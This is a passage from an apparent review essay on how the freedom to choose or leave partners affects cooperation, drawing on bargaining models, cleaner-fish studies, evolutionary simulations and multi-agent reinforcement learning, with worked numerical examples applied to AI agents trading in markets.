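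The split also affects who is tempted to cheat. Suppose the agents run the service every day with δ = 0.9, and cheating ends the partnership. Under a 5–5 split, the second agent loses only 1 a day if the partnership ends, so a single theft worth more than 9 would tempt it. The first agent loses 3 a day and resists any theft worth up to 27. Under a 4–6 split, both lose 2 a day and resist any theft worth up to 18. Giving a larger share to the agent with the better outside option can therefore deter it from cheating.

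### When only one side can leave

Cleaner fish are the best-studied case of unequal exit. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats parasites off other fish, its clients, which visit it at a fixed spot on the reef. It prefers to eat their protective mucus, and a client jolts visibly when it loses mucus. Most clients have no way to cheat in return. Some clients can visit several cleaning stations, while others can reach only one.

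Cleaner fish serve mobile clients first. Bshary and Noë (2003) report in *Biological Markets* that when a mobile and a captive client arrived together, the cleaner attended to the mobile one in 65 of 66 cases. A mobile client that has to wait tends to go elsewhere next time, whereas a captive one has to come back. They also describe an aquarium experiment that counts against the explanation that mobile clients simply carry more food. Cleaners chose between two plates with equal amounts of shrimp, and the experimenters removed one of the plates whenever a cleaner ate from the other first. Cleaners soon learned to start with the removable plate, typically doing so in 80% of trials.

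Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, ruled out differences between species by studying only the ornate butterflyfish. Some pairs had one cleaning station in their territory and others had several. Among fish of similar size, those with several stations got longer inspections, and cleaners broke off fewer of their visits, but cleaners bit them just as often. Bshary and Noë had likewise found, across species, that mobile clients suffered no fewer bites than captive clients of similar size.

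So clients that can leave get quicker and longer service but, as far as these studies show, not more honest service. Captive clients seem to compensate for being unable to leave through partner control. They chase a cleaner that bites them, and on their next visit it typically doesn't bite. When researchers moved cleaners to new stations, captive clients chased some of the newcomers without provocation, and the cleaners spent the first hours stroking these clients with their fins and not biting them. Mobile clients behaved normally from the start. Cleaners hardly ever bite predators, which could eat them, whether or not the predators can go elsewhere.

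A client that can neither leave nor retaliate does much worse. *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, a later review by Bshary and Noë, describes a pufferfish that swims too slowly to break off an encounter in time. It jolted at almost every touch from an adult cleaner, which suggests that the cleaners were living off it as parasites. The review also describes an experiment that removed almost half the cleaners from a reef. Clients had fewer alternatives, yet the remaining cleaners didn't bite more often. One explanation is that well-fed cleaners have less reason to risk being chased for another mouthful, so a stronger market position doesn't always lead to worse treatment.

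### Is an equal split a fair one?

Suppose two agents can split 10 units, one of them is chosen at random to propose the division, and a refusal sends both to look for new partners. Whatever split is customary, an agent can expect 5 on average from its next encounter, since it is equally likely to propose or respond. It should therefore refuse anything much below 5. If looking for a new partner loses a tenth of the value, proposers have to offer 4.5, and as that loss shrinks, the offer approaches 5.

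Debove, Baumard and André build on this idea in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, arguing that when partners contribute unequally, their shares depend on what each could get in its other encounters. *Free to choose* describes a broader theory by Baumard, André and Sperber, in which the freedom to change partners shaped human moral intuitions about sharing, punishing and helping.

The equal split in such results depends on both sides having equal prospects. It disappears if one side always proposes, even though both sides are still free to leave. Responders can then look forward only to another proposer's offer, so each proposer can offer slightly less than the last, until responders get almost nothing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein say that their kind of bargaining theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is. Bshary and Noë, who wrote the cleaner-fish review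 together, disagree about whether a cleaner that bites off a client's mucus is cheating. Bshary says it is, while Noë thinks the mucus may be part of what the market lets a cleaner take in exchange for its service. Even if Noë is right, that is little reason to call the exchange fair when the client is captive.

Equal splits also have other possible causes. Debove and colleagues list empathy, spite, random drift, spatial structure and alternating offers, and *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* derives fair division from the evolution of preferences. Debove and colleagues reply that the rival models on their list explain only equal division and that nobody has shown whether they can explain proportional shares. That is a reasonable test, but until someone applies it to those models, a fair-looking split is weak evidence that partner choice produced it. People choosing partners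 also consider more than how they share. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) found that adults preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one. Children may put efficiency first, as the title of *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* indicates.

### Agents that are locked in

An AI agent may find it hard to leave a supplier because the supplier stores its data, its tools work only with the supplier's interface, or nobody else sells the service. What follows is inferred from the models and the fish studies, not from studies of software.

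Suppose an agent gets 2 a round from its supplier and could get 2 from a rival, but would lose 5 once by moving. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the supplier can make its service worse by up to 0.5 a round before the agent gains by moving. If the one-time loss is 20, the supplier can take the whole 2. Lock-in makes the supplier less reliable but the agent more reliable, because the agent has more to lose if it cheats and is dropped.

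The effect on prices depends on the kind of bargaining. If the second agent in the forecasting example loses its outside option of 4, its share falls from 6 to 4 under the Nash solution. Under the outside-option principle its share stays at 5, because it would never have used the option. Lock-in should therefore reduce an agent's share most where an outage or a cancelled contract can end the talks when both sides want to continue.

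If suppliers behave like cleaner fish, a locked-in agent should expect to wait longer when capacity is short, even if it gets no more bad data than other customers. An operator that checks only for bad data would miss the delay. The pufferfish example suggests that being able to break off a single transaction also matters, so an agent that can't change suppliers may still protect itself by buying in small pieces and paying for each after checking it. It can also withhold payment, much as a client fish chases a cleaner that cheats. This works only if the loss matters to the supplier, and it may not matter to a single supplier with thousands of customers. If the supplier has built its own systems around one customer, neither side can leave easily, and retaliation can deter both from cheating.

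## Does freedom to leave increase cooperation when strategies evolve?

The calculations so far mostly show whether cooperation would last once agents practise it. They reveal less about how often a population starts cooperating, or how long it continues. *Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* points out that freedom to leave could increase or reduce cooperation, because it lets a cheat escape retaliation but also lets a cooperator discipline or leave a cheat.

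Researchers can use evolutionary models to weigh these effects against each other. Each agent in these models follows a fixed strategy rather than thinking ahead. Strategies that earn more get copied more, and mutation occasionally produces new ones. The results can depend heavily on which strategies the modeller allows. Khodarinova and Webb allowed only three, while Graser and colleagues allowed almost any.

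### The same population with and without exit

The simulations have 100 agents who play in pairs and know nothing about a new partner's past. Each agent's strategy is a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. In each state, the agent cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's latest move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs only two states. Mutations change the states and the rules for moving between them, and a long enough series can approximate any strategy.

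As before, each pair breaks up by chance with probability 1 − δ per round. Agents without a partner find one before the next round. About one mutation occurs for every 250 times an agent copies another.

Graser and colleagues ran the simulations with and without states that make an agent leave, for values of b from 1 to 6 (with c = 1) and of δ from 0.01 to 0.95. At every combination, agents cooperated at least as much when they could leave. Averaged over the whole range, cooperation was 42% higher in relative terms, so an average of 30% would become about 43%. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact number, because they chose somewhat arbitrarily to stop at b = 6. The difference would have been larger if they had stopped at 5 and smaller at 7. The direction of the result is more trustworthy, since it was the same under several ways of generating mutations.

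Even with exit, average cooperation never rose above 78.5% at any combination. Populations kept falling back into defection because of a weakness that exit doesn't fix.

### How a population loses its defences

In a population of tit-for-tat agents that cannot leave, everyone cooperates, so nobody retaliates. A mutant that cooperates whatever its partner does behaves like the others and earns the same, so selection neither favours nor removes it. Its descendants may still replace the whole population by chance, with a probability of 1 in 100 if there are 100 agents. An agent that always defects can then exploit everybody, though it could not have invaded the original population.

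Graser and colleagues call this an indirect invasion, and they prove that no strategy is safe from it, with or without exit. Self-interested agents need some response to cheating in order to cooperate, but as long as nobody cheats, an agent that has lost the response does just as well as one that has kept it.

In the model, keeping this ability does not lower an agent's payoff, but an AI agent that checks the records it receives has to use resources to do so. While everyone is honest, an agent that skips the checks would earn slightly more, so selection alone could remove the population's defences.

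### Sorting without information

Leaving can slow such an invasion down. To see why, compare two kinds of agent that both start a new partnership with one round of trust-building. If a partner defects after that, *retaliators* defect for the rest of the partnership, and *leavers* leave. Mix either kind with *cheats* that always defect and never leave. In the running example, with δ = 0.9, the formulas of Graser and colleagues give these average payoffs per round:

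| Share of cheats | Retaliators | Cheats among retaliators | Leavers | Cheats among leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.80 | 0.27 | 1.80 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

When cheats are rare, retaliation works better than leaving, because a retaliator keeps the cheat in the partnership and gives it nothing more, while a leaver frees it to find another victim. Once cheats are common, retaliators suffer because they are stuck too, and half of them may be in partnerships that yield nothing.

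Leavers avoid this through assortment, in which cooperators interact with each other more often than they would under random matching. A pair of leavers lasts ten rounds on average, as does a pair of cheats, but a leaver and a cheat separate after two rounds at most. As a result, most pairs at any moment consist of two agents of the same kind. If leavers and cheats are equally numerous, a leaver spends 84% of its rounds with other leavers, while a cheat spends only 16% of its rounds with them. This happens even if new pairs form at random and agents know nothing about strangers, since mixed pairs end sooner.

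Leavers do somewhat better because these cheats stay with each other. If cheats also left after two rounds to look for partners they could exploit, leavers would earn 1.11 in an evenly split population and cheats 0.43. The leavers' lead would be smaller but still large.

Assortment also makes it easier for cooperation to start. Among cheats that never leave, retaliators need to make up at least 5.6% of the population to spread, while leavers need only 1.2%.

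*Pushovers* cooperate from the second round onwards whatever their partner does. They are the harmless mutants that make an indirect invasion possible. In the running example, a rare cheat can begin to spread once pushovers make up 7% of a population of leavers, compared with 63% of a population of retaliators. This lower threshold makes leavers look more vulnerable, but the cheats exploit the pushovers, who stay with them, while the leavers get away and find one another. The pushovers therefore decline, and the cheats often decline after them.

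For b = 3 and δ = 0.8, Graser and colleagues find that cheats take over from fewer starting mixes of strategies when the other agents punish by leaving. This advantage appears only if mutations are frequent enough for cheats to arrive while some leavers remain. Once pushovers have replaced everyone, no agent punishes cheats by leaving, so the earlier form of punishment no longer matters.

Graser and colleagues prove that leavers earn more than retaliators in any mixture of leavers, retaliators and cheats where cooperation eventually wins. Retaliators earn more only when an agent that leaves is almost certain to meet another cheat. In the running example, this requires cheats to make up more than 95% of the matching pool, a level at which they are already winning.

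### Getting out of universal defection

Because cooperation keeps collapsing, its average level also depends on how quickly it recovers, and exit speeds recovery. In a population of agents that always defect, a mutant that defects and then leaves earns the same as the rest and can spread by chance. If it takes over, the slow-starting entrants described earlier can invade. They risk nothing because they cooperate only with a partner that stays past the first round, and these defectors leave before then.

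When agents can't leave, someone has to cooperate first and lose c, which is worthwhile only if the partnership is likely to last. The route to cooperation through exit works for any δ. In simulations with δ = 0.9, populations escaped universal defection sooner when agents could leave, for various values of b.

Populations that recover cooperation may still lose more to defection than they need to. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study pairs that start over whenever their moves differ. They find that evolution favours longer periods of initial defection than the best arrangement requires, because populations reach the longer periods from more starting points.

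### Leaving as the only response

In Graser and colleagues' model, agents can retaliate as well as leave. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, isolate the effect of leaving by removing retaliation. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects. It also has a fixed rule for whether to stay with a partner that cooperated, and another for a partner that defected, which makes eight possible strategies. They call leaving in response to what a partner did *conditional dissociation*.

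Their main example uses the payoffs of the data swap with 1 added to each. The population has 400 agents, and 5% of new agents are mutants. If agents live for fewer than about nine rounds on average, cooperation almost disappears. If they live for more than about 38, it becomes common from any starting point. In between, either outcome is possible.

One simulation started with cooperators that never left their partners. Defectors that stayed with cooperators and left other defectors soon displaced them, but then ran short of cooperators to exploit. Cooperators that stayed with cooperators and left defectors, in effect following Out-for-Tat, then took over.

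Defectors never disappear completely. When agents live for 20 rounds on average and mutations are very rare, the formulas in the paper imply that defectors make up about 9% of the population but 39% of the agents looking for a partner. Izquierdo and colleagues compare this to Gresham's law, under which people hold on to good banknotes and pass on the worn ones. Being left is a punishment because an agent must then look for a new partner in this pool, where defectors are more common.

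Cooperation is harder to sustain here than when agents can start slowly. A pair has to survive each round with probability of at least 0.75, whereas one round of trust-building brings the requirement down to 0.5. (In this paper, as in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's, δ is a single agent's chance of survival.)

Adding a delay before agents find new partners doesn't overturn the results, because defectors separate more often and so lose more from the delay. Adding strategies can change the results, since the same slow-starting entrants, for example, can invade and displace the defectors. The model shows that the freedom to leave can be enough to support cooperation, but the mixture it predicts may not last when agents have more strategies available.

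Exit produces assortment only if it depends on what the partner did. In *Cooperation in public goods games*, Wardil and Amaral (2018) study agents that drop out of a group at random, so no assortment arises. Cooperation can still spread in their model because, as the group shrinks, each member gets back a larger share of its own contribution, until it gets back at least as much as it put in.

### Mistakes, and sitting out

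All of these agents carry out their strategies perfectly, but real agents make mistakes, and one that leaves at the first bad file may abandon a good partner. *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd, 2025) includes such errors and compares all 162 strategies that respond only to the previous round. When pairs rarely break up by chance, cooperation is still much more common with exit than without it. Strategies that never leave, including tit-for-tat, almost vanish at moderate rates of error and experimentation. The advantage of exit may not hold where pairs often break up by chance.

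Agents that can't change partners may still be able to sit out a round. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, put agents in fixed groups of three. Each member can contribute to a pot, which is multiplied and divided equally among the participants. A member can instead take a small fixed payoff for sitting out and return later. Cooperation reached about 94% under conditions where compulsory participation produced little cooperation.

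Three families of strategies, together less than 1% of those available, dominated the population over 96% of the time. After a defection, agents using these strategies either sit out and then defect, or defect and then sit out, and they return to cooperation within three rounds of a mistake. Cooperation fell to 71.5% when Chen and colleagues removed these strategies from the simulation, and to 40.2% when they also removed every strategy that differed from these in a single response.

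Players never meet new partners in this model, so assortment plays no part. Sitting out punishes a defector while still earning the punisher something, and it lets a group escape mutual defection. It is therefore closer to partner control than to partner choice. It may be useful to an agent that depends on one supplier, if the agent can earn something while it pauses.

### Choosing among candidates

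So far in this section, agents have had to take whichever partner they drew. In Noë and Hammerstein's biological market theory, they can compare offers. Typically, traders of one kind make offers, and traders of another kind choose among them. Animals and plants have no courts, so a trade lasts only if each side does best by keeping to it. Hammerstein and Noë give the example of the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which feeds luminous bacteria whose light hides its silhouette from below. The squid can sense the light and eliminates bacteria that stay dark. If it couldn't tell them apart, bacteria would gain little by spending energy on glowing.

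The theory predicts better terms for whichever side is in short supply, not necessarily more cooperation. Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, tested this in the field. Subordinate wasps forage for a dominant breeder in return for a place in its group. They freed up nesting spots and provided additional nesting partners for whole subpopulations. The subordinates, who now had better alternatives, foraged less. More choice reduced the subordinates' help because the dominants had been getting it on favourable terms.

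When many potential partners are watching, agents may compete to look generous. Hammerstein and Noë credit Roberts with naming this *competitive altruism*, and Barclay (2013) also treats human cooperation as a biological market. *Why humans might help strangers* explains that nobody has to return the favor, because being chosen for a productive relationship can be reward enough. In the running example, a new partnership with one round of trust-building is worth 18. An agent that gives up 1 to help a stranger therefore gains on average if helping raises its chance of getting such a partnership by more than about six percentage points.

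Partner choice rewards helping only if potential partners can see the help. In the simulations for *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, agents could see a score that reflected how others had behaved. They cooperated about 52% of the time when they met at random, and 96% when they could use the scores to choose partners. If nobody sees the help, or if the score is unreliable, generosity towards strangers only lowers an agent's payoff. Leaving requires less information, since an agent only needs to observe its own partner.

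### When being choosy pays

Agents also need a reason to be selective. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta, Fromhage and Houston (2008) study how an agent's generosity evolves together with how much generosity it demands before it will stay with a partner. As in the simulations of Graser and colleagues, agents know nothing about a new partner beforehand.

A small example shows what choosiness depends on. Suppose an agent spends 0.75 per round on its partner, and partners receive three times what the other spends. Half of the candidates are more generous than the rest. A choosy agent leaves the less generous ones after one round, and an undemanding agent stays with anyone. With δ = 0.9, and assuming that the partners themselves never choose to leave, they earn the following on average:

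| Candidates spend | Rounds needed to find a partner | Undemanding agent earns | Choosy agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| 1 or 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 0.8 or 0.7 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 or 0.7 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

Choosiness helps an agent a lot when candidates differ widely, and it can still help when searching takes time. When candidates are nearly alike and searching is slow, a choosy agent does worse than one that accepts anybody. Similarly, in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, how much an agent loses by being choosy depends on how quickly agents meet new candidates and how long partnerships last, so agents should be choosy when searches are short and partnerships are long. A choosy agent must also learn what its partner is like soon enough. If learning this took ten rounds, the average partnership would end before the agent could act on it.

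Choosy agents make generosity worthwhile, because stingy agents keep losing their partners. But if everyone becomes equally generous, choosing between partners brings no benefit. Agents that accept anyone then do as well as choosy ones, or better if searching uses resources. Once these accepting agents are common, stingy agents can return, a process called indirect invasion. Mutations, mistakes and newcomers give agents a reason to stay choosy by keeping behaviour varied, and learning agents need a similar source of variation. In a market where most AI agents run on a few models with similar instructions, candidates may differ so little that being selective is not worth the effort, and agents that stopped checking would be unprepared for the first one that cheated.

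## Can reinforcement learners discover cooperation through partner choice?

A reinforcement learner changes its own behaviour by trial and error, unlike the agents in most of the evolutionary models. Most of the studies below use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After acting, it moves the estimate a little towards what it received. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another, which researchers call exploration. The learners are independent, meaning that each treats the others as part of its surroundings and doesn't try to work out what they are learning.

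Independent learners usually end up defecting under random matching, because nothing an agent does affects how its next partner treats it. In the data swap, sending junk then always earns more, so every agent learns to do it and everyone's payoff falls to 0. Partner choice can change this only if an agent's conduct affects whom it meets later and the agent gets enough experience to learn that it does.

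### Picking partners by their last move

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents play a game with the same payoffs as the data swap, plus 1 each. In every round, each agent picks a partner, which can't refuse. An agent picked by several others plays a game with each of them. Before picking, an agent sees only what each of the others did in its latest game. One small neural network learns whom to pick and another learns how to play, and both are rewarded only with the game's payoffs.

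Since an agent remembers only one move, it has four ways to play. It can always cooperate, always defect, copy its partner's last move (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite. The partner may have made that move against another agent, so a tit-for-tat agent can punish a defector that has never defected against it.

Cooperation emerges in four phases over thousands of episodes, each a batch of rounds after which the agents update what they have learned. At first the agents pick partners badly, so cooperating attracts nobody and they learn to defect. By about episode 2,500 they pick agents that have just cooperated, and cheat them. But cooperators now play more games than other agents, and some of the agents that pick them also cooperate, so cooperation starts to earn rewards. From about episode 5,000 more agents retaliate, and exploitation falls steeply. Mutual cooperation becomes the most common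 outcome around episode 10,000, when 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. After episode 15,000 the population is mostly cooperative and fairly stable. When paired at random instead, the same learners soon defected and never returned to cooperating.

The choice of payoffs may have helped cooperators through the second phase. A cheated cooperator earns 0, the same as if it hadn't played, so it loses nothing by attracting cheats. In the data swap, it would lose 1 each time. Adding the same amount to every payoff makes no difference when all agents play equally often, but here it rewards those that play more.

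During the third phase, the agents that always cooperated earned the most. When a tit-for-tat agent punishes a cheat, the others see that its latest move was a defection but not why it defected, so they pick it less often in the next round. Anastassacos and colleagues nevertheless argue that cooperation would not have emerged without the retaliators.

This happens because agents in this set-up cannot refuse a partner. A defector can still pick cooperators after they stop picking it. It looks for an agent that has just cooperated, but can't tell whether that agent always cooperates or will retaliate. As retaliators become more common, the defector more often gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Retaliation therefore partly makes up for the inability to refuse. The argument is convincing, but Anastassacos and colleagues infer it from the order in which strategies rose and fell, and didn't test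 it by preventing agents from retaliating.

The result also depends on how much the agents explore. When they explore more, they go through the phases faster but end up cooperating less, because random defections keep disrupting good partnerships. If they explore too little, they fail to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### How much do agents need to see?

A public record of everyone's last move is a simple form of reputation, but its availability is a strong assumption. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, removed that record. Agents remembered only how each of the others had last behaved towards them, and mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. Mutual cooperation rose above 40% when both agents in a pair, not just the one that picked, updated their view of whom to pick.

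They then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. In a population of 30, more than 90% of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation. This should be compared with the 40%, since both partners also updated their views in this version, but the improvement is still large for so little extra information. On average, an agent plays two games per round and now watches one more, in which it sees two agents' moves, so it sees roughly twice as many moves by others as before.

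Each observer in this model bases its decisions on its own accurate observations, so it never has to trust anyone else's account. This avoids most of the problems with ratings.

### Learning when to leave

In many settings, an agent can leave its partner but can't choose the next one. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let 20 agents learn both how to play and when to leave. If either partner leaves, both go into the matching pool and get a random partner.

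An agent that responds only to its partner's last move has four possible rules for leaving. Some researchers let agents learn these rules, while others impose a version of them on pairs:

| Rule | What an agent does | What happens to a pair when the rule is imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | Stays with a cooperator, leaves a defector | Stays together only if both cooperated |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | Leaves a cooperator, stays with a defector | Stays together only if both defected |
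| Always Stay | Stays | Stays together |
| Always Switch | Leaves | Splits up |

At first the agents defected and changed partners most of the time. By episode 3,000 many had learned to follow Out-for-Tat or Always Stay, although most still defected. They began learning to cooperate only after that. Nearly 80% cooperated by episode 100,000, and longer runs settled at around 85%.

Leung and Turrini explain why the agents learned when to leave before they learned to cooperate. An agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whether it cooperates or defects, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector. Following this rule, called Out-for-Tat, is therefore useful even to defectors. Once enough agents follow it, cooperators that meet tend to stay together and defectors lose the partners they exploit, so agents begin to benefit from cooperating.

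When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, a little over 80% of agents ended up cooperating, about the same as when agents had to learn the rule. Mutual defection declined sooner, so having to learn the rule mainly delayed cooperation.

There are two reasons for caution. First, each agent in this model sees its partner's last move, even if the partner is new and made that move against someone else. Tit-for-tat agents therefore see a defect-and-run agent's latest defection when they meet it, and they defect against it immediately. Second, when the agents explore, they try an action less often the further its estimated value falls below the alternative's. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperation may be less stable if agents keep making mistakes at a fixed rate, and they leave this for later work.

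Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, found that agents also discover Out-for-Tat on a network. Each of 1,000 agents either cooperates or defects with all its neighbours, about 30 on average, and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more. Agents learn only whether to keep or cut a link. If they can revise their links often enough relative to how often they copy each other, everyone ends up cooperating. Otherwise, some agents keep following Always Stay, which the researchers call loyalty, and defectors still have neighbours to exploit. Cooperation also takes longer to spread when agents have more neighbours, because each cooperator has more defectors to drop. The model makes cheating easier to avoid than it usually is, because an agent knows what its neighbour does before deciding whether to keep the link.

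### Meeting strangers

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies agents that have no information about newcomers and so face the defect-and-run problem in full. The agents can learn one way to play the first round with a new partner and another for all later rounds, with separate rules for leaving.

The agents learned a trust-building phase without being programmed to. Most came to defect in the first round, stay anyway, and then cooperate as long as their partner did. This is the slow start that economists derived from theory. While learning, some agents also discovered defect-and-run, cheating newcomers and leaving those that had cooperated. After the first round, this behavior is the same as Reverse Out-for-Tat.

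Cooperation settled at around 75%. About a quarter of agents were still changing partners each round, and new partners usually defect, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

One round of trust-building is only just enough to deter cheating here. Mutual cooperation yields 3, cheating a cooperator yields 5 and mutual defection yields 1. An agent that cheats an established partner gains 2, then loses 2 in the opening round with its next partner, when both defect. It breaks even if the next partner cooperates after that round, and does worse if that partner keeps defecting. Having some partners in the pool that keep defecting therefore helps deter cheating, as in the mixture of early and late cooperators that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara described.

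When agents could learn a separate response for the second round as well, most defected in both of the first two rounds. Cheating then became clearly unprofitable, but cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes, and the population was worse off than when agents had fewer strategies to choose from. Russell and colleagues attribute the limited cooperation to the difficulty of learning when there are more strategies to try and partners change often.

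Learning was also slow. The population needed about five million episodes of 20 rounds (100 million rounds per agent) to reach 75%, while Leung and Turrini's agents needed about two million to reach nearly 80%. Agents that lose money on each mistake could hardly learn this way in a real market. They would have to learn mostly in simulation, and what they learned would hold only if the simulated partners resembled the real ones.

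### Why agents have to differ

Simulations show that partner choice can lead learners to cooperate, but not what it depends on. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* derives a condition for a simplified case. Its payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b | 0 |
| Agent defects | b + c | c |

An agent gets b whenever its partner cooperates, and an extra c whenever it defects itself.

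Each agent has one probability of cooperating, which it uses in every round and with every partner. One agent at a time plays a short series of rounds with partners from the population, while one of the four rules decides whether each pair stays together. The agent then adjusts its probability using policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed them. Agents have no memory and can't retaliate, so any reason to cooperate has to come from the rule.

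Suppose the agent plays two rounds under Out-for-Tat. In the second round, cooperating loses it c, and there is no later round to make up for this. In the first round cooperating also loses c, but affects whom the agent plays next. Let μ be the average probability of cooperating in the population. If the agent defects, the pair splits up and the next partner cooperates with probability μ. If the agent cooperates, a partner whose own probability is y cooperates and stays with probability y, and then cooperates again with probability y. Otherwise an average newcomer replaces it. The chance that the agent's second partner cooperates is therefore the population average of

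y² + (1 − y)μ.

This equals μ plus the average of y² minus μ². The last two terms together are the variance V, which measures how much agents differ in their tendency to cooperate. Cooperating in the first round thus raises the chance of a cooperative partner in the second by V, which is worth bV. Adding up both rounds, cooperating beats defecting if

bV − 2c > 0.

In a population where half the agents cooperate 10% of the time and half cooperate 90% of the time, the average is 50%. Every agent differs from that average by 40 percentage points, so V is 0.4² = 0.16. If an agent cooperates in the first round, its partner also cooperates half the time, in which case the pair stays together. Nine in ten of the partners that stay belong to the more cooperative half, so partners that stay cooperate 82% of the time in the second round. New partners cooperate 50% of the time. On average, the agent's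 second-round partner cooperates 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent had defected.

With b = 20 and c = 1, those 16 percentage points are worth 3.2, leaving the agent with a net gain of 1.2, so learning increases cooperation. With b = 10, they are worth 1.6, leaving it with a net loss of 0.4, so learning reduces cooperation.

### How large must the benefit be?

The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. Putting V = 1/4 into the condition gives b/4 > 2c, or b > 8c. The paper's text gives the requirement for two rounds as b > 4c, but this doesn't follow from its formula.

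The 4 does have a place in longer series. In every round except the last, cooperating can improve the next partner. The paper's appendix shows that over H rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is at least

(H − 1)(bV − c) − c.

With V at its maximum, this is positive if b > 4cH/(H − 1). This threshold is 8c for two rounds and about 4.4c for ten, and it approaches 4c as the series gets longer. A smaller b is sometimes enough, because an agent that cooperates often can keep a good partner for several rounds, and the bound includes only the first of them.

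For the data swap, with b = 3 and c = 1, two rounds would require a variance of 0.67, which no population can have. Out-for-Tat could help such agents only if the series were longer, or if they could also retaliate or start slowly.

### Keeping defectors together

Under Always Stay and Always Switch, an agent's move doesn't affect whom it plays next, and agents without memory can't respond to the move in any other way. Cooperating therefore loses c in every round and gains nothing, and the paper proves that the whole population moves towards defection.

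Over two rounds, Reverse Out-for-Tat gives exactly the same condition as Out-for-Tat, even though it separates cooperators. In the example, an agent that cooperates always gets a newcomer next, and newcomers cooperate 50% of the time. An agent that defects keeps its partner if the partner also defected, and otherwise it gets a newcomer. The partners it keeps cooperate only 18% of the time, because nine in ten of them come from the less cooperative half. Averaged over kept partners and newcomers, a defector's next partner cooperates 34% of the time, again 16 percentage points less than a cooperator's.

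Out-for-Tat rewards agents that cooperate by giving them better partners, while Reverse Out-for-Tat punishes agents that defect by giving them worse ones. A learner responds only to the difference between the results of cooperating and defecting. However, agents are better off under Out-for-Tat because their partners cooperate more often on average. Reverse Out-for-Tat would also be hard to maintain without an authority, since two cooperators would have to leave each other and two defectors would have to stay together.

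### Why cooperation stops short, and how it starts

As agents become more cooperative, they also become more alike, so bV shrinks. Cooperation stops growing when bV equals 2c. In the example with b = 20, this happens when V falls to 0.1. Solving the paper's equations for this case gives cooperation rates at that point of about 31% for the less cooperative half, up from 10%, and about 95% for the other half, up from 90%, for an average of 63%. If everyone always cooperated, V would be 0 and defecting would again be the better strategy. Graser and colleagues' populations lost their defences in a different way, but that also began when everyone was cooperating.

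The condition also means that a population of identical agents can't start cooperating this way. If every agent cooperates half the time, a partner that cooperated once is no more likely to cooperate next time than a stranger is, so an agent gains nothing by keeping it. Copies of one trained model with the same instructions could have this problem, unless their experiences make them behave differently.

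In practice, they often will. The calculation so far follows the average effect of learning, but each agent learns from its own games, and luck affects the result. The paper's second model includes this randomness. In its simulations b is 3 and c only 0.1, so a partner's move changes an agent's reward 30 times as much as the agent's own move does. Some agents happen to cooperate when rewards are high and become more cooperative, while others become less cooperative.

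These differences can be enough to start cooperation. One set of simulations, with 1,000 agents, began with a variance of 0.05, below the 0.067 that the two-round condition required. Under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into one group that mostly cooperated and another that mostly defected, although the averages alone would predict a slide into defection. Such groups tend to persist because an agent that almost always makes the same move changes its behaviour very little at each update.

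The learning rate, which sets how far an agent adjusts after each series of rounds, determines how quickly such differences appear. When all agents started at exactly 50%, slow learners averaged out their good and bad luck and stayed too similar for cooperation to take hold. Faster learners diverged sooner, and some of them formed a cooperative group. If a population already varies enough, though, the paper proves that average cooperation will rise at first if the learning rate is low enough, because luck is then less likely to overwhelm the incentive. The proof doesn't guarantee that cooperation will last.

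### What the equations leave out

The paper uses a mean-field model, which replaces an agent's individual partners with draws from the distribution of the whole population. New partners therefore come from the whole population, not the matching pool, where Izquierdo and colleagues found defectors to be more common. Drawing from the pool would make losing a good partner more harmful than it is in the model, but would also make finding one harder.

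Only one agent learns at a time, while its partners keep their probabilities fixed. In a market where all agents adapt at once, what an agent learned about its partners may soon be out of date. The paper leaves simultaneous partner selection to future work. The agents also lack the memory they would need to defect first and cooperate later, as the learners in *Defection at First Sight* did.

Finally, the agents don't choose the rule. Imposing Out-for-Tat requires something, such as a platform, that observes both moves and separates the pair, so enforcement is no longer decentralized. Leung and Turrini's agents learned to follow the rule by themselves, but they could see a new partner's last move and had two million rounds to practise.

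## What happens when people can choose and leave their partners?

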